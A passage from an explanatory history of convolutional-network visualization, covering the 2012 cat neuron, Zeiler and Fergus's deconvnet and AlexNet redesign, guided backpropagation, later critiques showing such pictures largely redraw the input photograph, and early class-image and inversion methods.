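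Whether the 2012 unit counts as a cat neuron depends on the standard. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, cite it as an example of researchers' interest in grandmother cells, and they set a strict standard, under which a true grandmother cell for cats would fire strongly for all cats and for nothing else. The 2012 unit fails that standard because it misclassified a quarter of the test images. Gale and colleagues suggest that a more lenient standard might be reasonable, in which a unit, at some threshold, should detect more than half of the class and give more hits than false alarms. The cat unit meets the second condition on its own test set, by at least 2,840 images, but its accuracy isn't enough to determine whether it meets the first.

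Le and colleagues were not consistent about the name either. They describe the network as "sensitive to" cat faces in their abstract but call the units detectors in their conclusion. "Sensitive to" fits the evidence better. Training made the unit respond more to cat faces than to most other things, as both the comparison with templates and the computed picture support. "Cat neuron" is a fair shorthand as long as nobody takes it to mean that the unit can recognize cats reliably or that the network's information about cats is all in that unit.

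Agrawal and colleagues tested the second of these ideas on an AlexNet-type network trained with labels. Cats were among the few classes for which they found a fifth-layer channel that came close to a grandmother cell. Even so, a classifier for cats needed two channels to reach half the accuracy it had with all 256, and 20 to reach 90% of it. Most other classes needed 30 to 40 channels or more.

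## The deconvolutional network at New York University, 2013

A computed image such as the 2012 cat face shows one pattern that excites a unit, but not how much a real cat can differ from that pattern and still excite the unit. Zeiler and Fergus, at New York University, raised this objection to activation maximization in general, and added that the method needs a carefully chosen starting image. They instead found the photographs that most excited each channel of an AlexNet-type network, and used a deconvnet to trace each response back to the pixels. They also used pictures made this way to look for faults in AlexNet, changed its first two layers, and measured whether the new network made fewer mistakes.

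### A method for learning without labels

The group had originally built deconvolutional networks to learn features from unlabelled images. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described an image as a sum of small filters placed at various positions:

image ≈ Σ z(k) ∗ f(k), with the sum running over all channels *k*.

Here f(k) is a filter and z(k) is a map of activations. The star stands for convolution, which puts a copy of the filter at every position, scales it by the activation there, and adds up the copies. Training finds filters that suit all the images. For each image, the computer must also search for maps that reproduce it with as little activity as possible. The network is called deconvolutional because this search undoes a convolution, much as sharpening a blurred photograph does. A convolutional network needs no search, because it calculates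 its activations from the image in a single pass. The three-layer deconvolutional networks, trained on pictures of fruit and city scenes, learned edges, then corners and junctions, then boxes and sets of parallel lines.

At that time the group had reasons to avoid labels. In *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010), Zeiler and Fergus wrote that convolutional networks did well on handwritten digits but less well on harder data. They blamed vanishing gradients (the training signal fades as it passes down through many layers) and the inconveniently large amount of labelled data such networks need.

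The next version, described in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011), added max pooling. Pooling discards the position of each maximum, so the researchers recorded those positions, which they called switches. With the switches, they could project a single fourth-layer activation down to the pixels. One such projection showed little more than a woman's hair. When they tested the network without switches, spreading each value evenly over its pooling block blurred the images, and putting it in the centre of the block made them jittery. Object recognition got worse in both cases.

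Zeiler explained the move to labelled training in his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014). The search for activations was too slow for millions of images, storing the results took too much memory, and adding labels to the old method made it unstable. AlexNet's success was another reason. The change was fairly easy because a deconvolutional network performs the operations of a convolutional network in reverse. In its new role, the deconvnet uses filters from a trained network and switches from that network's pass over one photograph, so it needs no training or search of its own.

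### From one activation to the pixels

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a photograph through the trained network and record the switches at every pooling layer.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: move each value to the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: pass the values down through the layer's own weights, transposed.
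6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels. (Layers without pooling skip step 3.)

Suppose a 2 by 2 block of activations has 1 and 7 in its top row and 3 and 2 in its bottom row. On the way up, pooling keeps the 7, and the switch records its position as "top right". On the way down, suppose the value 4 arrives at this block from the layer above. Unpooling puts the 4 at the top right and zeros in the other three positions, and does not restore the original 7. The 4 reflects how strongly this place is connected to the chosen activation, and the switch only determines where it goes. If the block's largest activation had been at the bottom left, as it might be for another photograph, the same 4 would have gone there. AlexNet-type networks pool overlapping 3 by 3 blocks, but the principle is the same.

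Step 5 reverses the direction of a filter. In the forward pass, a filter multiplies several inputs by its weights and adds the products to get one number. The transposed filter multiplies one number by each of those weights and adds each result to the position its input came from. In the toy network with pixels 3, 4 and 6 and the filter (−1, +1), the pooled activation was 2 and came from the second pair of pixels. Unpooling gives (0, 2), rectifying changes nothing, and the transposed filter sends −2 to the middle pixel and +2 to the last. The projection is (0, −2, +2), which is the gradient multiplied by the activation.

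In a deeper network, the projection and the gradient can differ, because backpropagation sets values to zero wherever the ReLU did so in the forward pass, while the deconvnet sets negative values to zero as it projects back toward the input. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the backpropagation rule but found the pictures "significantly less clear", so they chose between the rules by how the pictures looked.

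The result resembles a small piece of the photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out. Much of that resemblance comes from the switches. For his thesis, Zeiler took a smaller network, trained to choose its pooling positions partly at random, and projected its activations for a photograph of a horse. When the positions were completely random, almost all of the horse's structure disappeared from the projection, especially when the lower layers were randomized. Later critics questioned how much of a deconvnet picture describes the unit.

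### What the layers responded to

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, which took 12 days on one graphics processor. They then ran it on the validation set, a separate 50,000 photographs. For each of a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5, they took the nine strongest activations, projected each one separately, and printed the projections beside the patches of photograph they came from. The nine projections show some of the variety in the patterns that activate a channel.

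Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer channels responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Many fourth-layer channels were specific to one type of object, such as dog faces or birds' legs. In the fifth layer, the projections showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely different positions.

An earlier version of the paper, from November 2013, also supports part of this progression with a measurement that doesn't depend on interpreting pictures. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs and recorded how much the activations in the first and seventh layers changed. Small changes to the image affected the first layer dramatically and the seventh much less. The network's output was stable when an object was moved or enlarged, but generally not when it was rotated, unless the object looked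 much the same at several angles of rotation.

Zeiler and Fergus's best example of what a projection adds to a photograph is the fifth-layer channel whose projections picked out the grass behind the objects. The projections are good evidence of what the channel responded to in its nine photographs. To conclude that it detects grass in general, one would also want to know whether it responds to an empty lawn and ignores the same objects indoors. Zeiler and Fergus do not report such a test.

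Zeiler and Fergus also followed channels through training. At eight points between the first and the 64th pass through the training photographs, they projected each channel's strongest activation. The lower layers settled within a few passes, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They concluded that researchers should let such networks train until they stop changing. However, the pictures exaggerate some of the changes, because the projection changes abruptly when a different photograph starts to activate a channel most strongly, even if the channel itself has changed only slightly.

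### Covering part of the photograph

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position they recorded the network's probability for the correct class and the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. If a projection shows what excited the channel, covering the region it highlights should reduce the channel's activation.

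In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the projection showed the dog's face, and the channel's activation fell when the square covered the face. The probability of "Pomeranian" fell too, and if the ball was still visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". These changes showed that the network was using the dog itself, and not just the surroundings, to recognize it.

The experiment is more convincing than a judgement by eye, since the activation could have stayed high, which would have shown that the projection was wrong. Zeiler and Fergus took it to validate all their other pictures too, which is a lot to conclude from the three photographs in the published paper, each tested on only its strongest channel. A grey square also tests location more than content. It can show that the channel's activation depends on something in the region of the face, but not whether it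 depends on the eyes and nose that stand out in the projection.

The other two photographs showed that a channel can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the network's answer. In one, labelled "car wheel", the strongest channel responded to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended mostly on the wheel. In the other, of an Afghan hound, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the correct answer depended on the dog. The classifier combines many channels, so a clear picture of the most active one may not explain the network's decision.

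In the November 2013 version, Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of images to test whether the network treats the same body part alike in different animals. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the same part in each, such as the left eye, and noted which activations rose and which fell. They compared every pair of dogs and counted how often the changes went in different directions. In the fifth layer, this disagreement score was 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts of the dog. Masking an eye therefore had a somewhat similar effect in every dog, although the network was not trained with labels for eyes. In the seventh layer the difference almost disappeared, with scores of 0.068 to 0.069 for the facial features and 0.073 for random parts.

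### Repairing AlexNet's first layers

Zeiler and Fergus next used visualization to look for faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters showed very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between, and some were "dead", showing no distinct pattern. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, a false pattern caused by sampling a fine pattern at points too far apart.

The aliasing was caused by the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves between positions. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4. Suppose an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A filter that moves 4 pixels at a time lands on a slightly different part of the pattern each time, so its responses look like those to much broader stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. With a stride of 2, the filter samples the stripes often enough to avoid this.

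Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the stride from 4 to 2 and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, and the aliasing disappeared from the second-layer projections. They needed the deconvnet only to find the aliasing, because first-layer filters can be seen by printing their weights. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which calls the new network ZfNet, makes the original fault sound worse by reporting that only a few units were active in AlexNet's first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus wrote only that their new first layer had fewer dead features.

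They measured the improvement by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. Their copy of AlexNet had an error of 18.1% on the validation photographs, close to the 18.2% its inventors published. The redesigned network had an error of 16.5%.

Besides the new first-layer filter size and stride, Zeiler and Fergus used a stride of 2 in the second layer. Their network also had all the connections in layers 3 to 5, many of which AlexNet lacked because its inventors had split it between two graphics processors. During training, Zeiler and Fergus saw a few first-layer filters grow until they dominated the rest, so they scaled down any filter that exceeded a fixed size. They do not report how much each change contributed to the drop of 1.6 percentage points.

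The paper's best result, an error of 14.8% on the test photographs, owes much to factors other than the redesign. It comes from averaging the predictions of six networks. Five were copies of the redesigned network, which together reached 15.3%, and the sixth had more channels in layers 3 to 5. On the validation photographs, the redesign lowered the error from 18.1% to 16.5%, and averaging and the wider sixth network lowered it to 14.7%, so more than half of the total drop came after the redesign. In the fairest comparison between groups of networks, five AlexNets had a test error of 16.4%, 1.1 points more than the five redesigned networks.

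### What a lower error rate is evidence for

According to *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 review of the field, a major weakness of visualization is that its interpretation is subjective and usually done by the people who invented the method. The redesigned network's error rate did not depend on anyone's impression of a picture, because it was a count of wrong answers on 50,000 labelled photographs. The network could easily have done worse than AlexNet. The New York group had at least shown that someone could act on such pictures and get a network that made fewer mistakes.

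But the error rate is only indirect evidence about the pictures, because the redesign could have helped even if the diagnosis was wrong. Halving the stride gives each first-layer channel about four times as many units, 110 by 110 instead of 55 by 55, so the network keeps more detail whether or not aliasing did any harm. Other changes also reduce the error. Simonyan and colleagues reached 17.7% with a narrower network of the AlexNet type, trained on images in which they had blanked out random parts.

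Zeiler's thesis has a more direct comparison. It describes a network that kept AlexNet's large filters and its stride of 4 but had more channels in layers 3 to 5. The validation errors of the four single networks are as follows:

| First layer | Layers 3–5 with 384, 384 and 256 channels | Layers 3–5 with 512, 1,024 and 512 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 11 by 11 filters, stride 4 | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| 7 by 7 filters, stride 2 | 16.5% | 16.0% |

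Adding channels therefore reduced the error as much as the redesign did, without any repair to the first layer. The network at the top left is also the only one with the missing connections, so restoring them may explain part of both improvements. Among the wide networks, which all have the full connections, the error is only 0.4 points lower with the smaller filters and strides. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so a difference that small might change if someone repeated the training. The redesign probably helped, but by itself it may have reduced the error by much less than 1.6 points.

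The 2013 ImageNet contest provides some further support, though only in the contestants' own words. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists an entry by Zeiler and Fergus with a test error of 13.5%, and one that Zeiler submitted under the name Clarifai, which won with 11.7%. In the descriptions of both entries, the contestants say that deconvnet pictures helped them choose the architecture. Another contestant, Andrew Howard, reached 13.6% by varying the training and test images more and combining networks that worked at different resolutions. His description does not mention visualization.

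Zeiler and Fergus also used error rates to measure how much the network depends on a given layer, which the projections do not show. They removed layers 3 and 4, whose projections had shown textures and dog faces, from their copy of AlexNet and retrained it from scratch. The error rose only from 18.1% to 22.1%. Removing the two fully connected layers below the output, which hold most of the network's weights, raised it to 22.4%. Removing all four layers at once raised it to 50.1%, and they concluded that the network's overall depth matters more than any one part of it.

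## Whether deconvolution shows the unit or the photograph

A deconvnet picture depends on the chosen unit, but also on the photograph, which supplies the switches. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers at Oxford, Freiburg and Rice University worked out how much each contributes. They found that in the higher layers, most of what people see in such a picture comes from the photograph rather than the unit.

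### One difference from the gradient

In December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus released their paper, Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with backpropagation, one type of layer at a time. In a convolutional layer, backpropagation sends values down through a flipped copy of each filter, just as the deconvnet does. At a max pooling layer, it sends each value to the position of the maximum, as the deconvnet's switches do.

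Backpropagation and the deconvnet differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation passes a value back if the forward input was positive, and the deconvnet does so if the value itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which requires both conditions.

Suppose the ReLUs of three units received 2, −1 and 3 on the forward pass, and the values coming back down are −3, 4 and 5. The three rules give different results:

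| Rule | A value passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the forward input was positive | (−3, 0, 5) |
| Deconvnet | the backward value is positive | (0, 4, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0, 5) |

The −3 belongs to an active unit that lowered the chosen activation. Only the plain gradient keeps this kind of negative evidence. The 4 belongs to a unit that was inactive for this photograph. The deconvnet keeps it, even though a small change to the photograph would leave that unit at zero. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither the deconvnet nor their own rule computes a true gradient.

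### A network without pooling

The Freiburg group changed the rule because it had built a network with no max pooling. The group wanted to know which parts of a convolutional network are necessary, so it replaced each pooling layer with a convolution of stride 2. The ImageNet version had 12 convolutional layers and fewer than 10 million weights, about a sixth as many as AlexNet. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of the validation photographs, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet.

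Without pooling there are no switches, so a deconvnet picture depends only on the unit and the weights. This made the network a good test of what the method can show about a unit by itself. In the first three layers, the deconvnet produced clear patterns. The striped edge filters that most networks have in their first layer appeared only in the third. In higher layers, the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognizable structure.

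Springenberg and colleagues thought the reason was that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, while a unit in a high layer responds to many, so no single picture can represent it. To get a reasonable picture, the researcher has to supply a photograph that selects one of those patterns. They pointed out that a deconvnet with switches relies on a photograph in this way, so it does not directly show what a unit has learned.

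Guided backpropagation still depends on the photograph through the record of which ReLUs were active, which replaces the switches. To compare the methods, the group replaced the strides in the trained network with 2 by 2 max pooling, which provided switches. For the top layers, guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so the group also tried a network trained with pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation still produced cleaner pictures. However, the group judged this by eye, and a cleaner picture is not necessarily a better description of the unit, because the extra detail could have come from the photograph.

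### Changing the unit and keeping the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, tested this possibility at Oxford. They treated the backward pass as a function of two things: the unit it starts from, and the information stored on the forward pass. The stored information consists of the switches and the ReLU masks, which record which ReLUs were active. The deconvnet uses only the switches, while the plain gradient and guided backpropagation use both. (Mahendran and Vedaldi call guided backpropagation DeSaliNet, which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, describe as a reinvention of the Freiburg rule.)

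Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the stored information fixed, and changed only the starting point, using the most active unit in a layer, then another unit picked at random, and then a random positive mixture of all the units. The three pictures barely differed, though they should have looked different if they described the units. This held for both the class scores and the last pooling layer, directly above the fifth convolutional layer, though the resemblance was closer for the class scores. They concluded that such pictures are a poor way to characterize units directly, especially deep ones.

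They also measured how much information about a photograph the switches and ReLU masks contain. They trained networks to reconstruct photographs from another network's output, giving some of them the switches, the masks or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches than with the masks, and using both reduced it by another 15%. They compared this stored information to the phases in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Replacing all the strengths with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges in the photograph recognizable. Switches and masks similarly record where filters responded but not how strongly.

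Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight variants of the backward pass, and the edges of the photograph appeared only in those that set negative backward values to zero. The switches improved clarity only slightly. Zeiler and Fergus had chosen the deconvnet's rule for its clarity, which seems to come largely from redrawing the photograph's edges.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested whether the pictures pick out the main object. For each of 4,276 photographs, they computed a picture for the highest class score and used it in a standard segmentation program to outline the object. Each outline's score was the area it shared with the true outline divided by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, the average was 57% for the plain gradient, 56% for guided backpropagation and 48% for the deconvnet. A fixed blob, the same for every photograph, scored 46%, so the deconvnet pictures were almost useless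 for finding the object.

They noted that activation maximization does not have this problem, because it starts from noise instead of a carefully chosen photograph, and the switches and masks change as the image does.

### Why a random network can redraw a photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained mathematically how the copying happens. They began with an untrained network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer with ReLUs and a fully connected layer that outputs class scores. They proved that if the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class score approximately reproduces the input image.

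For example, suppose an image patch has two pixels, (1, 0), and four filters are applied to it: (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Their weighted sums for this patch are 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, so only the first two filters are active. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, each multiplied by a positive number from the layer above. If both numbers are 1, the total is (1.2, 0), which is a brighter copy of the patch.

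With many random filters, the active ones have a positive dot product with the image patch. When they are added together, their components in other directions cancel out, so the sum resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation redraws every patch this way, and the overlapping patches add up to the whole image. The choice of class changes only the multiplier on each filter, and with enough filters these differences average out.

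The other two rules do not redraw the image in this network. The plain gradient allows negative multipliers, and if the two active filters receive 1 and −1, the total is (0, 1.6), which does not resemble the patch. The deconvnet also includes inactive filters, and with multipliers of 1 all four add up to (0, 0). Nie and colleagues proved that with many filters both rules produce random noise.

With max pooling, the deconvnet also starts to redraw the image. Pooling keeps the largest value in each block, and because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, that value usually comes from a position where the filter was active. The switches therefore send most of the backward signal to active positions, much as the ReLU masks do in guided backpropagation. However, the switch still selects a position when the filter was inactive throughout a block, and only one position receives the signal when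 the filter was active at several. Nie and colleagues suggested that these differences from guided backpropagation might cause the odd texture in many deconvnet pictures.

Their experiments with a photograph of a tabby cat agreed with the theory. In a random network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat and the deconvnet produced noise. When they added a pooling layer, the deconvnet also produced a recognizable cat. In a random version of VGG-16, a 16-layer network from Oxford, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

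Filter size matters because a filter that covers few pixels has few directions to average over. Nie and colleagues shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and connected every hidden unit to all of it, but even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 small filters. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, later proved a similar theorem under weaker assumptions. The random weights need only be equally likely to point in any direction. The theorem also covers several newer methods that alter the backward pass.

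### Changing the class

In a trained network, the filters respond to particular patterns, especially edges, and patches that excite no filter disappear from the picture. Nie and colleagues therefore described the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as partial image recovery. To test whether the class matters, they used a trained VGG-16 to compute pictures of the tabby for its top class and for several random classes. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvnet and guided pictures stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the pictures for two random classes was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods.

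They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The plain gradient changed a great deal, but the other pictures hardly changed, even though the classification had.

The fully connected layers help explain this. Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer and found that their weights had very similar distributions. They argued that signals from different classes therefore produce nearly the same picture once they pass down into the convolutional layers. Replacing the fully connected layers with random ones barely changed the guided picture, but the convolutional layers' weights determined how much of the background disappeared.

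Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the plain gradient also changed little when they swapped the unit, whereas Nie and colleagues found that it changed greatly. Both could be right if the gradient highlights the same general area while the values of individual pixels change. A person looking at a fuzzy picture would notice the area, while a pixel-by-pixel distance would mostly reflect the individual values.

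Later tests randomized the network's weights instead of changing the class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this layer by layer, from the top of a trained network down, and reported that guided pictures never changed. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that this claim was too strong, because a bug in the code had kept the pictures identical even after the early layers became random. Its own experiments still showed that deconvnet and guided pictures were independent of the later layers' weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 review of attribution methods, still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such checks.

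Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that most ImageNet photographs show one centred object. A correct picture would highlight that object, but a picture from a random network might too, so their resemblance proves little. They joined small photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided pictures from the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those from a random network highlighted both halves.

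Guided pictures can therefore depend on what a network has learned. This is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which trained filters determine which patches disappear. But Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, so their results do not show that a picture is specific to one class or unit within a network. They also did not test the deconvnet.

### How far the criticism applies to the New York pictures

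Most of these experiments started from a class score, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had projected channels in convolutional layers and compared nine photographs for each. As Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledged, the photographs themselves are informative because they are the ones that excite the channel most. A reader could look for what the nine patches have in common even if every projection were a plain copy of its patch, but that comparison requires only the photographs, not a deconvnet.

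The criticism still applies to convolutional channels, even though they lie below the fully connected layers that Nie and colleagues used to explain why the class hardly matters. A convolutional unit also sends its signal down through many filters, so the same averaging can redraw the part of the photograph the unit depends on. The closest test to New York's fifth-layer pictures is the swap of units at AlexNet's last pooling layer, where the choice of unit made little difference.

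The pictures of lower layers are more trustworthy. The Freiburg group got clear patterns from its first three layers without using any photograph. Zheng and colleagues started guided backpropagation from the most active tenth of the units in a VGG-16 layer, then from the least active tenth of those that were active at all. They measured how closely each result resembled the photograph. The two results differed noticeably in the lower layers, but the difference disappeared in the higher ones.

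Zeiler and Fergus's experiment with the grey square does not establish whether deconvolution shows the unit or the photograph, because a mere copy of the photograph would probably have passed it. The most active unit in a channel lies roughly where the channel's pattern is, and a projection can cover only the part of the photograph that the unit depends on. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this limit explains why such pictures seem focused, and the focus was much the same when they used random weights. A channel that responds to a dog's face would therefore give a picture of the face even if the backward pass simply redrew that part of the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus also wrote that the projections exaggerate the distinctive parts of an image, such as the eyes and noses of dogs, but those parts also have strong edges, which the deconvnet tends to redraw for any unit.

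The grass channel is harder for the critics to explain. Its projections showed the grass in the background but not the objects in front of it, which a copy of the photographs would have included. Trained networks also tend to lose the background and keep the edges of the main object, as Zheng and colleagues found with a bird among leaves and branches. The channel itself therefore probably had some influence on the projections. A good check would be to project a different channel from the same place in the same nine photographs and see whether the grass still stands out.

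This dispute matters least for the diagnosis of AlexNet's early layers, because every projection passes through the first layer's filters and their stride of 4, whichever unit it starts from. A picture can therefore reveal aliasing in those layers even if it contains little information about the chosen unit.

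## Class images at Oxford and fooling images at Wyoming, 2013 to 2015

The Oxford paper that compared the deconvnet with backpropagation also described a way to picture a class without a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximization to the class scores of an AlexNet-type network, and believed they were the first to do so. Le and colleagues had needed a labelled test set to find their cat unit, but Simonyan's network had learned from labels, so each class already had its own output unit. The class images contained recognizable parts of objects. By the end of 2014, however, researchers at Wyoming and Cornell had found images that are unrecognizable to people but that networks label with near certainty.

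### Climbing the class score

The Oxford group looked for the image

**x*** = arg max S(c, **x**) − λ‖**x**‖²,

where S(c, **x**) is the score of class *c*, ‖**x**‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is 2λ**x**, so each step adds a little of the score's gradient and shrinks the whole image slightly. The Montreal group had fixed the norm in advance. Here it settles where a larger image would cost more in penalty than it gains in score. For a linear unit with weights 3 and 4, the best image is (3, 4) divided by 2λ. With λ = 2.5 that is (0.6, 0.8), the same image that the Montreal procedure finds for a norm of 1.

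The search started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training photograph because the group had subtracted that average from every image during training. They added the average back to the finished picture. They maximized the class's raw score rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. When they tried maximizing the probability, the results were "not visually prominent".

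*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) mentions dog faces, fox ears and cup handles among the recognizable features in the Oxford images. These features often appear several times in one image. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the experiment with three networks and stronger priors. They could easily identify parts of the right object, or several whole ones, but called the images "fragmented and scrambled". They took this to suggest that the class scores hardly depend on an object's pose or on whether something hides part of it.

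A penalty on the squared norm limits the size of the pixel values but does not depend on their arrangement. Four pixels with values 1, −1, 1 and −1 receive the same penalty as four pixels with the value 1, so the penalty does not specifically discourage high-frequency patterns.

### Rebuilding a photograph from one layer

A prior that does discourage them came from Oxford in 2014, in work on a different question. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a photograph survives in each layer of a network. They ran a photograph through the network, kept only the activations Φ₀ of one layer, and searched from random noise for an image that produces the same activations. This is called inverting the layer. Apart from some scaling, the search minimizes

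‖Φ(**x**) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R(**x**) + λ₂V(**x**),

where Φ(**x**) stands for the layer's activations for image **x**. The first term measures the mismatch. R adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps them within a normal range. V is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

V(**x**) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2), with the sum running over all pixels (i, j).

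In a row of four pixels, for any β, the alternating values 0, 1, 0, 1 have a penalty of 3 and a single edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, has a penalty of 1. A gradual change, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, also has a penalty of 1 if β is 1, but only ⅓ if β is 2. Both settings discourage rapid alternation, and the higher one also favours gradual changes over sharp ones. With β = 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated spikes in the image at the points where the network samples it. With β = 2, the spikes disappeared, but the edges looked washed out.

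Unlike the deconvnet, this method takes no switches from the photograph. All the detail in a reconstruction must come from either the prior or the chosen layer's activations, so the reconstructions are better evidence of what that layer retains.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from the output of every layer of a copy of AlexNet that had not been trained on them. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost exact, and those from the later convolutional layers were still faithful but increasingly fuzzy. The fully connected layers produced arrangements of parts that were similar but not identical to those in the photograph. A photograph of a flamingo, for example, became several flamingos or pieces of flamingo at different places and sizes. Some visual elements survived even in the 1,000 class scores. An abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class also left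 distinctive traces in every layer. The deep layers lose much of an object's position and layout but keep a good deal of its appearance, which is consistent with the scrambled class images.

The match was close, and for the class scores the remaining mismatch averaged 8.5% of the typical distance between the scores of two different photographs. Weighting total variation a hundredth as heavily reduced the mismatch to 5.3%. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that a much weaker prior still gives very accurate inversions, but with "barely any resemblance to a natural image". The class scores alone therefore cannot explain why a reconstruction looks like a flamingo, because unrecognizable images fit them at least as well.

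Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the strength of the prior partly by eye, reasoning that the method should produce meaningful images. In the 2015 paper, they checked this choice with 13 people, most or all of whom were not involved in the research. Each person saw pairs of reconstructions made with different strengths of prior and picked the one whose content was easier to understand. The participants preferred at least a weak prior for all four layers tested, and a strong one for the deepest. This suggests that the prior makes the images easier to understand, but nobody was asked to work out what a layer had retained.

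### Random mixtures of units

Activation maximization and the deconvnet both begin by choosing a unit. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether there is good reason to single out individual units. Their co-authors included Erhan and Fergus, who had helped introduce the two methods.

The group ranked images by a random mixture of all the units in a layer, which they called a random direction. Each unit gets a random weight, and an image's score is the weighted sum of its activations. With two units weighted 0.8 and −0.6, an image with activations 5 and 1 scores 3.4, while one with activations 5 and 6 scores 0.4. The top images for this direction excite the first unit but not the second.

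They compared the top images for random directions with those for single units, using test digits for a small network and validation photographs for AlexNet. In both cases the top images shared recognizable properties. One unit picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that single units are no more interpretable than random directions, and that the meaning lies in the activations of the layer as a whole.

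If so, even a perfectly accurate picture of a unit would show something arbitrary. But the evidence was a few rows of images that the researchers themselves judged by eye, and top images show only what produces the strongest responses.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested the claim by counting the concepts that individual channels detected. They used images in which people had outlined and named objects, parts, materials and textures. For each of the 256 fifth-layer channels in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the area shared by the marks and the concept's outlines exceeded 4% of the total area the two covered. They then replaced the channels with 256 random mixtures of them by rotating the whole set of activations. The rotation loses no information,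 since the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that units and random directions are equally interpretable. One difference is that Bau and colleagues could count only the concepts on their list, while someone looking at a row of digits can name any feature the digits share, such as a loop at the lower left.

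The activation function may be what makes units special, because it acts on each unit separately. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) supports this idea, reporting that rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, but not in a version without the activation function at the layer under study. However, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes directions, found by a search rather than at random, that are more interpretable than individual units.

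### Confident labels for unrecognizable images

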